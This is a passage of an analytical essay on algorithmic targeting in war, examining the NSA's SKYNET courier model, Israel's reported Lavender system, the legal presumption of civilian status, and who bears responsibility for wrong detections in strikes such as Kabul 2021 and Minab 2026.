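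Drones seldom identify people themselves. In video with 10 centimetres to a pixel, a face is about two pixels wide, and an overhead view shows mostly hair. Drones usually locate a handset or follow someone whom another source has identified. Even a correct identification does not protect the people nearby. Yee writes that American drones killed more than 200 people in Operation Haymaker, a campaign in Afghanistan in 2012 and 2013, and that about 90 percent of them were not the intended targets.

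### The missing answer key

Yee, a philosopher in Hong Kong, argues that governments should use machine learning at most to identify particular people they already consider terrorists, and never to pick out unknown members of that class, because the models may not measure what they are meant to measure. People agree on what height is and can check a measurement with a second ruler, but they disagree on what a terrorist is. A review of more than 100 definitions found little in common except violence, and agencies of the same government use different definitions. The model therefore learns the labellers' own judgement of who is a terrorist. The meaning of the term also changes over time, so a model trained on one decade's cases may measure something else in the next.

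Yee also complains that models give conflicting results, and contrasts one that reached 95 percent accuracy with another whose false-positive rate was as high as 21 percent. This comparison is his weakest evidence, because one model predicted which weapon attackers would use and the other predicted where they would strike.

An army could reply that it needs no theory of terrorism, because under the law of war it only has to establish whether a man is a fighter or is taking a direct part in hostilities. That question usually has a true answer, but outsiders rarely know it. Armies can confirm some members, perhaps not typical ones, from captured membership rolls, confessions and the obituaries that armed groups publish for their dead, but no document lists everyone who is not a member. Anyone counting false positives usually has to either assume that people they know nothing about are innocent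 or trust the same intelligence files that supplied the labels.

Looking only for known individuals does not avoid the problem entirely, because officials must first decide that each one may be attacked. Hardly anyone disagreed about Yee's example, Osama bin Laden, but a minor figure would be harder to decide on. Even when officials disagree about a named man, though, the evidence they argue over at least concerns him. American staff collected intercepted calls, messages and the contents of captured computers in a file called a "baseball card" and sent it up for approval. Officials relying on a bad file can still kill the wrong man, but a reviewer can ask where each item came from.

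### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, made the best-documented attempt to find unknown members of a group. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of top-secret slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked, describes the attempt. The agency had the phones of a few couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and wanted to find other people who used their phones in similar ways.

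The agency obtained call records from Pakistan's main phone companies showing who called whom, when, and through which phone mast, but not what anyone said. The search covered about 55 million phones that had been detected in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. For each phone, software computed 80 features of travel, daily routine and calling habits, such as how many masts it had used and how many calls it received a day. The couriers, for example, travelled more than typical Pakistanis.

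Analysts first averaged the couriers' features and scored every phone by its distance from that average. This worked badly, so they moved to a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Did the phone use more than 30 masts this month?", that the software derives from a random part of the training data. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. A person can read any one tree but can't get a usable rule from reading hundreds of them.

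The agency tested the model by hiding each known courier in turn, training the model on the others and on 100,000 random phones, and checking how high the hidden courier scored. The table gives the share of random phones that the model wrongly flagged when the threshold was high enough to miss half of the couriers. The last column shows how many of the 500 top-scoring phones, out of the full 55 million, were already marked for surveillance.

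| Method | Random phones flagged | Already under surveillance, top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 0.64 expected |
| Average of known couriers | 20% or 43%, depending on the features | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest, with extra training phones | 0.008% | 21 |

At these rates, the program would wrongly flag 99,000 of 55 million phones (0.18 percent) or 4,400 (0.008 percent). If Pakistan had 100 such couriers, the best version would find 50 of them along with 4,400 other people, a precision of about 1 percent. That may be precise enough for choosing whose calls to look at next, but not for choosing whom to attack.

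The error rates themselves are also doubtful. The slides describe holding the tested courier out of the training data, although some critics suspected in 2016 that the agency had tested the model on the same couriers it had learned from, which would have made the results nearly worthless. A stronger criticism is that the seven courier phones all came from one network, while the comparison phones came from the whole country. Training on six colleagues makes the seventh much easier to recognise, especially if they all use the same roads and change phones in the same way, so the test shows little about couriers who work for someone else. Seven is also a very small sample. If the model found four of the seven, the true share it would find could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 90 percent.

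Analysts took the extra training phones from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns, so the model was partly learning what analysts already thought a courier's travel looked like. Some of the 21 phones under surveillance in the top 500 may have been training phones, unless the agency had removed them. The extra phones also made the results slightly worse on a measure that rewards putting the hidden courier very near the top of the list.

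The agency took the 21 as a sign that it was "on the right track", and 21 is far more than the 0.64 in 500 expected by chance. But that chance figure implies that about 70,000 of the 55 million phones were already under surveillance, for all sorts of reasons. The Intercept (2015) found members of Pakistan's spy agency among the top hits, and one entry labelled only "Sikh Extremist".

The highest-scoring phone that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed bin Laden and received his taped messages, and his work required him to travel and to call people close to al-Qaeda. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied. That label does not seem to have come from SKYNET, because he already had a number on an American watch list of over a million names. His phone did behave like a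 courier's, but a journalist on that beat makes many of the same journeys, so the model's match was weak evidence that he belonged to al-Qaeda.

SKYNET used both learned models and written rules. A companion set of slides, also published as NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), lists the rules alongside the courier models. The rules pick out phones that only receive calls, phones whose owners keep swapping SIM cards, and people who have travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month. Analysts then reviewed the results, for example by checking who else was near the same mast when the traveller arrived.

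Nobody outside the government knows whether a SKYNET score ever led to a drone strike. Yee writes that the CIA used SKYNET for strikes in Pakistan, but the slides mention only surveillance. Deeks, in *Predicting Enemies*, describes such a pattern-recognition program as a way to find people who might have useful intelligence, which fits the slides better. But Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", so it is plausible that SKYNET was used for strikes.

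Zaidan sued, arguing that his place in SKYNET had put him on a list of people to be killed. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed his claim as speculation, noting that he had not alleged a strike on anyone on the SKYNET list. The judge allowed a second journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, to continue his case because he had survived five attacks in Syria within three months. The government then invoked state secrets, and a court ruled in its favour, according to Reprieve, the charity that represented him.

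The scoring that the slides describe used only phone records and did not involve drones. A drone could have followed a flagged person afterwards to watch or attack him.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His report, *Lavender*, relies on unnamed intelligence officers. The system gives people a score from 1 to 100 and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the report. Officers set the score above which a person counted as a target.

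Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) adds technical detail from an Israeli officer's talk in February 2023. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021, which Human Rights Watch believes to be Lavender or a close relative. It uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. The army has a list of people it considers militants, and everyone else is unlabelled, which means that some of them are militants too. The model learns to distinguish people on the list from people off it. To turn its output into the chance that someone is a militant, engineers typically use

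*chance of being a militant = s ÷ c*

where *s* is the model's estimate of the chance that such a person is on the list, and *c* is the share of all militants who are on it. If *s* is 0.2 and the list covers a quarter of all militants, the chance is 80 percent. If the list covers half of them, it is only 40 percent. The army cannot count the militants it does not know about, so *c* is partly a guess. The formula also assumes that listed militants are typical of the rest, and it fails if the army mostly knows the ones who talk a lot on the phone. Human Rights Watch calls the method largely "unsubstantiated guesswork", which is too harsh as a description of the mathematics but fair about this use of it.

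The features the model uses are not public. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed the intelligence unit behind the tool, describes a very similar machine and gives examples of features, such as being in a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Such changes may have helped identify militants in 2021, but in October 2023 the army ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and a great many civilians changed their addresses and often their phones. Unless somebody retrained the model, these changes would have raised innocent people's scores.

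Lavender was reportedly right about 90 percent of the time. According to Ynetnews, intelligence staff checked a random sample of its predictions, and the army approved wide use because of the results. If the figure held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly. The main worry is that the checkers probably used the same sort of intelligence files as the model, and would have missed any mistake in them. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since with a sample of 300 it would be about 3 percentage points either way.

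The figure also applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. One officer said that commanders were "always pressuring us" for more targets, and the quickest way to get more is to lower the threshold. If 90 percent of the 20,000 highest scorers are marked correctly but only 60 percent of the next 17,000 are, precision over all 37,000 is 76 percent, and nearly 9,000 people are marked wrongly.

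Reviewers could have caught some of the errors. But one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male, according to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would catch the error if a woman was carrying a fighter's phone, but not if his brother was carrying it.

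The army rejects this account. It says Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and not a list of confirmed operatives the army may attack (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). It also denies using AI to identify militants and says analysts must examine each target independently (The Conversation, *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*). A spokesman repeated the defence on 7 April (UPI, 2024).

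The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A database can hold scores and still be a list of targets if officers use it as one. The denial that AI identifies militants is harder to reconcile with the officer's talk. The *Washington Post* later complicated the first account of the reviews, reporting that the army did require human intelligence to back up Lavender's predictions but relaxed the rule when the war began, and that some soldiers attacked without it. Practice may well have differed between units and months. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems, though the evidence suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

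The known descriptions of Lavender focus on phones and social ties, and do not establish that drone video was used to calculate the scores. Drones watched Gaza constantly, however, and could help find a marked man or confirm that he was at home. Another tool, reportedly called "Where's Daddy?", used phone locations to alert officers when a marked person entered a particular place, often his family's house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has such a tool. It adds that phone locations alone are too imprecise for an attack, so an army that relied on them could bomb the wrong house even if it had identified the right man.

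### In case of doubt

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I provides that a person shall be considered a civilian in case of doubt. A person therefore does not have to prove that they are a civilian, and a force that has no evidence either way must not attack them.

States disagree about how much doubt is needed for the rule to apply. Some doubt has to be tolerated, since nobody in a war is ever quite certain. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only where "substantial doubt" remains, and does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that an attacker may target a person only if it is reasonable, given the available information, to believe that he is a combatant. In its law-of-war manual, the Pentagon used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption, but since July 2023 it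 has told commanders there to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

None of these standards sets a number, and lawyers have mostly been glad of that. A soldier with a second to decide cannot calculate a probability, and a published figure of 80 percent would look like permission to be wrong one time in five. But with software, somebody has to set a numerical threshold. Some lawyers favour a sliding scale, in which an attacker needs less certainty when his own troops are in immediate danger. On that view, a drone crew should need more certainty than an infantryman, because nobody is shooting at the crew and they can often wait.

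Human Rights Watch argues that scoring a whole population reverses the presumption of civilian status by treating everyone as a possible target. Scoring alone doesn't necessarily do this, since a model can give nearly everyone a low score and the army can leave those people alone. The objection is much stronger against the reported reviews of high scores. If a high score stands unless an officer finds a reason to reject it, and he has 20 seconds to look, the marked man is in effect presumed to be a fighter.

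### Ninety-five men out of a hundred

Suppose an army knows from a reliable source that 95 of the 100 men in a compound are fighters and the other five are hired cooks. One man walks out alone, and nobody can tell which sort he is. May a drone attack him because there is a 95 percent chance that he is a fighter? (Bombing the whole compound raises a different issue, because the fighters would then be the targets and the attacker would weigh the cooks' deaths as incidental harm.)

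Philosophers of law know this puzzle from a case that Charles Nesson described in 1979. Of 25 prisoners in a yard, 24 kill a guard and one refuses to take part. A prisoner picked at random is 96 percent likely to be guilty, yet hardly anyone thinks a court should convict him on that figure, even though courts convict people on the word of less reliable witnesses.

One answer is that the intuition is wrong and only the probability matters. If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a fighter, an attack requires a 90 percent probability that the target is a fighter, and 95 percent exceeds that. A powerful argument for this view is that an army attacking 100 men on the word of a scout who is right 90 percent of the time would kill ten civilians, compared with five if it relied on the compound figure. Anyone who allows the scout's word but forbids the figure has to explain what justifies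 the five extra deaths.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1986 explanation was that evidence against a person should be causally linked to what he did. The man's firing of the mortar caused the scout to report it. The figure of 95 in 100 has no such link to the man at the gate, and would be the same if he were a cook.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher made a related point in 2012 and tied it to incentives. If the man had not been a fighter, the scout would probably have reported something else, but the compound figure would have been the same. People who know that the army will act on such figures gain nothing by staying out of the fighting. The cook is as likely to be shot as he would be if he took up a rifle. The argument applies well to war because armies want civilians to have a reason to stay civilian. A defender of the figure can reply that the cook could leave the compound, but that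 doesn't help a prisoner or a man who lives there.

Martin Smith looks at what would need explaining if the belief turned out to be false. If the scout is wrong, something must explain the error, such as bad light or a lie. If the man from the compound is a cook, nothing needs explaining, since five of the men had to be cooks. This describes the intuition well, but it is less clear why the need for an explanation should matter to the cook.

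Of these, the incentive argument seems the most useful for war. It gives a reason to be wary of the figure, though it does not make the extra deaths disappear. In practice the law may settle many cases without the philosophy. Attackers have a duty to verify the target, and a drone that has found a man walking alone can usually follow him. If he goes to a mortar pit or a vegetable market, the army has evidence about him in particular. The puzzle remains only when the attacker cannot wait, and then the attacker usually has other evidence too, such as whatever made the matter urgent.

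Scores like Lavender's fall between the cases of the scout and the compound. They depend on what a person did, so they are not purely statistics about a group. If Zaidan had not travelled and made calls as he did, SKYNET would have scored him lower. But the scores may depend on the wrong acts. Giving up journalism would have lowered Zaidan's score, although his journalism was never evidence of fighting. An officer who knows only that a man's score is above the threshold, and that 90 percent of such men are militants, is reasoning just as he would about the compound.

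### Being watched and scored

Most people whom an army watches and scores are never attacked, but a score can still harm them by influencing whether soldiers stop, search or detain them. Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, expects armies to adopt algorithms like those that help American courts judge how dangerous a defendant is. These could affect many people, since the United States detained at least 150,000 in Iraq and Afghanistan. Deeks thinks such tools could reduce human bias. But detainees can hardly contest scores they don't know about, and she wants the military to explain openly what the tools are for and which laws govern them.

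The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015) warned that treating Zaidan's normal contacts as evidence of terrorism could discourage other reporters from talking to militants. Stored data can also leak. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data in the source code of an Israeli army website, including the surnames of the largest families in each of Gaza's 620 blocks.

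International human rights law protects privacy and requires any interference with it to be necessary and proportionate. During a war, the law of war affects what counts as arbitrary interference, so the protection is weaker when armies collect the most data. Lahmann (2025), in *Self-determination in the age of algorithmic warfare*, thinks privacy is the wrong basis for assessing this surveillance. He examines Gaza and the West Bank, where Israel uses drones, balloons and face-recognition cameras, tracks phone locations and monitors online activity. The Israeli army says drones and balloons cover all of Gaza at all times.

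According to Lahmann, much of this software looks for departures from past behaviour, and political action by a people often begins with one, when a crowd gathers that nobody planned or foresaw. He takes this idea of spontaneity from Rosa Luxemburg and Hannah Arendt. He argues that the right to self-determination includes a right to act together politically, so a system that treats every departure from routine as a threat suppresses the spontaneity that right depends on. He adds that the law of war makes matters worse, because an army can justify ever more surveillance by pointing to its duty to tell fighters from civilians.

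The last point is the most original, and it is hard to answer. Better verification requires more data, and the law of targeting doesn't specify how much is enough. It is plausible that some people will stay at home if joining an unusual crowd can raise their score and a high score can get their house bombed. It is hard to measure how many, because there is no record of demonstrations that never happened. But his main conclusion, that such systems *inevitably* stop people from acting spontaneously, is too strong. People may gather despite knowing that a drone is overhead, and not all politics is spontaneous.

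Armies have serious reasons for surveillance. Groups such as al-Qaeda wear no uniforms, so an army that may attack only their fighters has to learn who they are. With less information, it might hold fire more often or bomb less precisely. The attack of 7 October 2023 killed about 1,139 people in Israel, and militants took around 250 hostages. A state that has suffered such an attack will want warning of the next one. But the attack came from one of the most closely watched territories in the world, so extensive surveillance did not ensure that anyone noticed the important information.

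The best success story is the hunt for bin Laden, in which the CIA used calling patterns to track an al-Qaeda courier to the house in Pakistan where bin Laden was hiding. The case is much better evidence for following a particular suspect than for scoring 55 million phones in the hope of finding others like the courier's.

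## Who answers for a wrong detection

An army that relies on flags to choose targets will sometimes kill the wrong person. Suppose software labels a farmer's pickup a "truck with a mounted gun" because it is carrying a pipe. An analyst accepts the label, a commander orders a strike, and the farmer dies. His family may ask who is responsible, which could mean several things.

### Cause, blame, crime, repair and explanation

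| Kind of responsibility | What it depends on | Who might have it in the farmer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the death | Whether an act made a difference to it | Everyone from the person who labelled the training images to the commander |
| Being to blame | Whether a person acted wrongly without a good excuse | The analyst, if the pipe was plain to see and she did not look |
| Criminal liability | Whether a court can prove an offence, including the state of mind it requires | The commander, if he knew the man was a farmer |
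| A state's duty to repair | Whether its forces broke international law | The government, which would owe the family compensation |
| A duty to explain | Whether there is a credible allegation of serious wrongdoing | The military, which has to find out what happened and account for it |

A person or institution can have one kind of responsibility without the others. A labeller who draws boxes on 10,000 images and gets one wrong may help cause a death without deserving blame. A careless analyst may be to blame and still have committed no crime. The government may owe the victim's family money even when no court could convict anybody.

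The duty to explain matters most at first, because nobody can settle the other questions without knowing who saw what. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* notes that a state must investigate once there is a credible allegation, even if no violation has been confirmed. It also says the law requires public disclosure, but the rules it cites are about investigating and prosecuting, so the legal duty to publish is much less clear.

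### The people behind a flag

| Person | What they decide | When they would be to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Rule author | Which conditions set off the trigger | They leave out an obvious innocent case, such as night road crews |
| Data labeller | Which examples count as targets | They guess, and mark the guesses as certain |
| Developer | What the model trains on, how to test it and what the screen shows | They skip tests in conditions like those of the war, or hide the results |
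| Whoever sets the threshold | How doubtful a flag may be and still go through | They lower it to get more targets without checking how many more are wrong |
| Analyst | Whether the flag is right | They accept it without looking, although they had time to look |
| Commander | Whether to use the system, how long reviewers get and whether to attack | They rush the reviewers, or attack despite doubts they know about |

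The analyst is easy to blame because they had the last good chance to catch the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An analyst with 80 seconds for each flag and no second source of evidence probably didn't choose either limit, so a fair investigator would want to know who did.

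### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think a learned trigger can kill the wrong person and leave nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about learning machines in general. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over it.
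2. When a learned trigger picks the wrong target, nobody could have foreseen the error. The developer did not write the condition, and the commander cannot read it.
3. The machine is not to blame either, because it cannot understand what it did or suffer a punishment.
4. So nobody is to blame.

Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong.

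The second premise is true only of particular errors. Suppose tests show that 10 percent of a model's flags are wrong, and an army attacks 200 targets that it flagged. About 20 of those attacks will be mistakes, though nobody can predict which ones, and the chance that none will be is less than one in a billion. Hardly anyone thinks a drunk driver is excused because he couldn't predict whom he would hit.

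Foreseeing a harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy for it. Surgeons know that some of their patients will die, and they operate anyway because the operation is worth the risk. A commander is to blame if the risk was not worth taking, or if he failed to take an easy precaution that would have reduced it.

If engineers tested the model carefully in similar conditions and it failed in a way nobody had thought of, perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a careful driver hits a child who runs into the road. Sparrow could reply that learned triggers will make such cases common, but commanders would then learn to foresee them.

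Blame can also be spread too thinly, which is a harder problem. If six people each do their part correctly 98 percent of the time, at least one of them makes a mistake in about 11 percent of cases, even though each has a good record. A long chain of people using paper maps would have the same gap between individual and overall error rates, so machine learning is not the cause.

### Commanders, reckless choices and states

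Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for crimes by subordinates that he failed to prevent or punish. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, it is enough that a military commander *should* have known of the crimes. A civilian superior, such as a defence minister, must have known or have consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. (Just Security applies this stricter test to commanders, which makes them look safer than they are.)

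Command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A drone cannot commit a crime, and an analyst's honest mistake is not a crime. The doctrine can therefore apply to a commander whose staff knowingly pass unchecked targets, but not to one whose software fails while everyone is acting in good faith.

Recklessness fits that second commander better. A reckless person knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. Maven's models reportedly succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines. A commander who had seen that figure and let the same models choose targets there would be taking a risk he knew about, even if he didn't know which targets would be wrong.

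Whether a reckless attack on civilians is a war crime is disputed. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that such an attack can count as wilful. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and according to Just Security, anything less probably would not support a prosecution under it. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024) proposes legal responsibility for recklessness, among other reforms. It opens with the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 staff and patients and which the commanding general explained as a mistake.

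State responsibility does not require finding a guilty person. Whatever soldiers do on duty counts as an act of their state, and a state that breaks the law of war must pay compensation. The United States accepted this obligation in a 1907 Hague convention.

But the duty to pay depends on a violation, and lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake counts as one. According to Just Security, international law requires that the target actually be a military objective, while the United States considers it enough that the attacker reasonably and honestly believed it was. On the American view, the farmer's family may be owed nothing if the attacker reasonably and honestly mistook the pipe for a gun. This responsibility gap exists whether the detection came from a rule, a learned model or a person with binoculars.

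Families also have few ways to bring a claim. The United States sometimes makes condolence payments, but it can refuse to, and paying is not an admission of fault. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes making states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no person was at fault. This seems a sensible way to compensate families, since the state chose the weapon. It would do less to prevent further mistakes, unless the payments were a noticeable expense for a defence ministry.

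### Tracing an error and proving what people knew

A written rule makes an error easier to trace. When the roadside-bomb rule flags a farmer, an investigator can check whether the farmer met all four conditions. If he did, the rule was too broad, and its author and whoever approved it have to account for that. If he did not, the software measured something wrongly. A learned trigger has no written conditions to check, so the investigator has to examine the training images, the tests and the choice of threshold.

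Blame also depends on what people knew, and a learned model can leave better evidence of that than a rule. Engineers usually measure a model's errors before anyone uses it, since they have no other way to tell whether it works. Someone who approved a threshold at which 40 flags in 100 were wrong cannot easily claim not to have known about the errors. People who write rules often don't measure errors because the rule looks sensible. If officials ever measured how often the rule "armed men in trucks" picked out the wrong men, they did not publish the result.

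Signature strikes also show that a rule helps outsiders only if they can read it. The people who applied the criteria for these strikes could presumably have said exactly why they chose each target, but the families of the dead could not find out which criteria they had used.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. The American military then received warnings of another attack, involving a white Toyota Corolla, and analysts followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. He gave colleagues lifts, stopped at the office and loaded containers of water to take home. The analysts thought the containers held explosives.

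General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the *New York Times* had reconstructed Ahmadi's day. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss at the time. In December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody.

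Confirmation bias means treating new evidence as support for what one already believes. Aid workers give people lifts, visit offices and carry heavy containers at least as often as bombers do. Seeing Ahmadi do these things should have done little to raise the odds that he was a bomber, but each stop apparently made the analysts more certain.

The official accounts blame people's reading of the video, not software. People made the judgements and Said could interview them, so the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe does not arise. Still, the official position was that nobody deserved punishment. That position is defensible for the analysts, who feared another bombing within hours and might hide their next mistake if they expected to lose their jobs over this one. It is harder to defend for the institution, because Said recommended new procedures against confirmation bias,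 a well-known problem that the military could have planned for earlier.

The United States did somewhat better on the other duties. It admitted the error within three weeks, publicly described the review, and promised the family payments and help leaving Afghanistan.

### Barisha, October 2019

In the raid on al-Baghdadi's compound in Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound at the time, according to Shabibi. Barakat survived, but his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo were killed.

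The detection helped to cause the deaths, since the commander could hardly have attacked a vehicle nobody had noticed. But the vehicle was real, so the detector's developers seem to have done nothing wrong. If Barakat's account is true, the fatal error was treating the three men as a threat. Nothing in the published account suggests that Maven made that judgement, and a label such as "vehicle" could not have justified it.

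How much blame the commander deserves depends on what else he knew and how long he had. American troops were close by in the dark, and a car near the raid could have carried fighters coming to help al-Baghdadi. That excuses a good deal of haste, though less if he could have had someone watch the car for another minute.

Maven's part in the attack was still secret when the US military rejected Barakat's claim, and it became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. For more than six years, Barakat could not ask what the software had flagged because he did not know that any software was involved. Civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there, but that does not show what happened to the three men in Syria. To judge their case, someone outside the chain of command would need the records of the detection and the commander's decision.

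### Minab, February 2026

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026 is included here because it is the best-documented recent example of a wrong target passing through AI-assisted targeting, although the weapon was a ship-launched cruise missile, not a drone.

According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, a UN fact-finding mission reported that the school had been open since 2016, was separated by a wall from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and had murals, signs and a playground. The missile was a Tomahawk, which only the United States fires in this war. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The UN mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media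 gave higher totals, 168 in some reports and 182 in others.

The reasons for the strike are less certain, because they come from anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry. The Defense Intelligence Agency reportedly still listed the building as part of the naval base, and officers at Central Command used that entry to create the coordinates. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, adds that analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. CNN's sources said that the targeting software itself displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

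These accounts are consistent, so an outdated label was probably the main cause. AI's role is less clear. In March Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who had worked from old information. Bloomberg's sources later said that the site had been entered into Maven with the wrong label and that Maven had then recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff had shown a form of automation bias by expecting the software to catch outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since reportedly changed the software to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

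Both versions can be true. People made the original error, and the software passed it on, perhaps making it look more reliable than it was. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

The faulty entry was a plain database label, much closer to a written rule than to a neural network. Anyone with access could read it and object. In 2019 someone more or less did, but in the wrong system. The label's readability did not prevent the error, and it has not yet led to anyone being held responsible.

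If the reports are right, many people contributed to the strike. The analysts of 2019 did the most useful part of the job but may have been unable to change the main record. The Central Command officers who used the old entry could have compared it with a recent satellite image. Hegseth's Pentagon had cut the staff who work on civilian harm by about 90 percent, from ten people to one at Central Command, and none of them carried out the optional review of the site. Someone also decided to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush is harder to justify when a force attacks planned targets on a date it chose.

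Responsibility for a wrong detection seems to lie more with senior leaders than with junior officers. A junior officer who trusts the official database has a fair excuse, unless the screen showed a warning. The leaders who set the date, the number of targets and the size of the staff had time to think about each decision.

### Was Minab a crime?

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It held that the failure to update the database and check the building "went beyond mere negligence", because the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department dismissed the report. UN findings like this are not legally binding, though courts can use them.

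The charge of recklessness depends on whether staff received a meaningful warning. If they saw an alert that the intelligence was old and went ahead to save time, somebody knowingly took a risk. If the alert never reached them, or appeared on so many targets that it meant little, negligence seems the more accurate word. The public cannot tell which happened, and the mission had no access to the American records that would show it.

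The word "indiscriminate" is also awkward, because the mission concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, whereas an indiscriminate attack usually has no specific military target. The word could still apply if a school is never a military target, whatever the attacker believes, but that reasoning makes every mistaken attack look indiscriminate. Lawyers have criticised the report on more than one ground. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) calls the analysis unconvincing in its title, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. In April, Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, had argued that a reckless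 attack may be criminal even if nobody meant to hit a school.

Just Security suggests a less serious charge, dereliction of duty under American military law. A prosecutor would have to show that a person had a duty to check the target, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to carry it out, even through negligence. The prosecutor would not have to prove intent to hit a school. But the offence covers only uniformed service members, so it could not be used against Hegseth, a civilian analyst or Palantir. The trial would not examine the most senior civilian decisions, and the defendant might well be a captain.

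The number of missiles also matters. Just Security describes three hits, the second on the prayer room where the principal had taken the children after the first. Other reports mention two missiles, or at least one. An investigator has one decision to examine if a crew launched them all together, but has to ask what people knew by the time of the later ones if anyone could still have stopped them.

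The United States had announced no compensation for the families by early October, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). A government can pay compensation without admitting a crime, so payment does not have to wait for these legal arguments to be resolved.

### What an investigator needs

| Record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| The image or data that the software used, with its date | Whether signs of the mistake were visible |
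| The model version, or the text of the rule | Whether engineers can reproduce the flag |
| The confidence score and the threshold | How doubtful the flag was, and who accepted that much doubt |
| What the screen showed | Whether the analyst could see the score, the age of the data or a warning |
| Every click, with its time | How long the check took, and who dismissed a warning |
| Test results from before the system entered service | What error rate the people who approved it knew about |
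| Orders and staffing | Whether reviewers had the time and the power to refuse |

With the saved model and the saved frame, engineers can repeat the original detection and test what the model responded to. If the team has retrained the model since and thrown away the old version, this is impossible. Keeping old versions is cheap. A detector small enough for a drone might take up 200 megabytes, so a copy for every night of a year would need about 73 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. (Language models can give different answers to the same question, so for those the military has to save the answer too.)

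A record that an analyst spent only three seconds on a target is fairly good evidence that she didn't study it, but a record of three minutes doesn't prove that she did, since she may have been away from her screen. The same record can also protect her if it shows that 90 flags arrived in the last hour of her shift.

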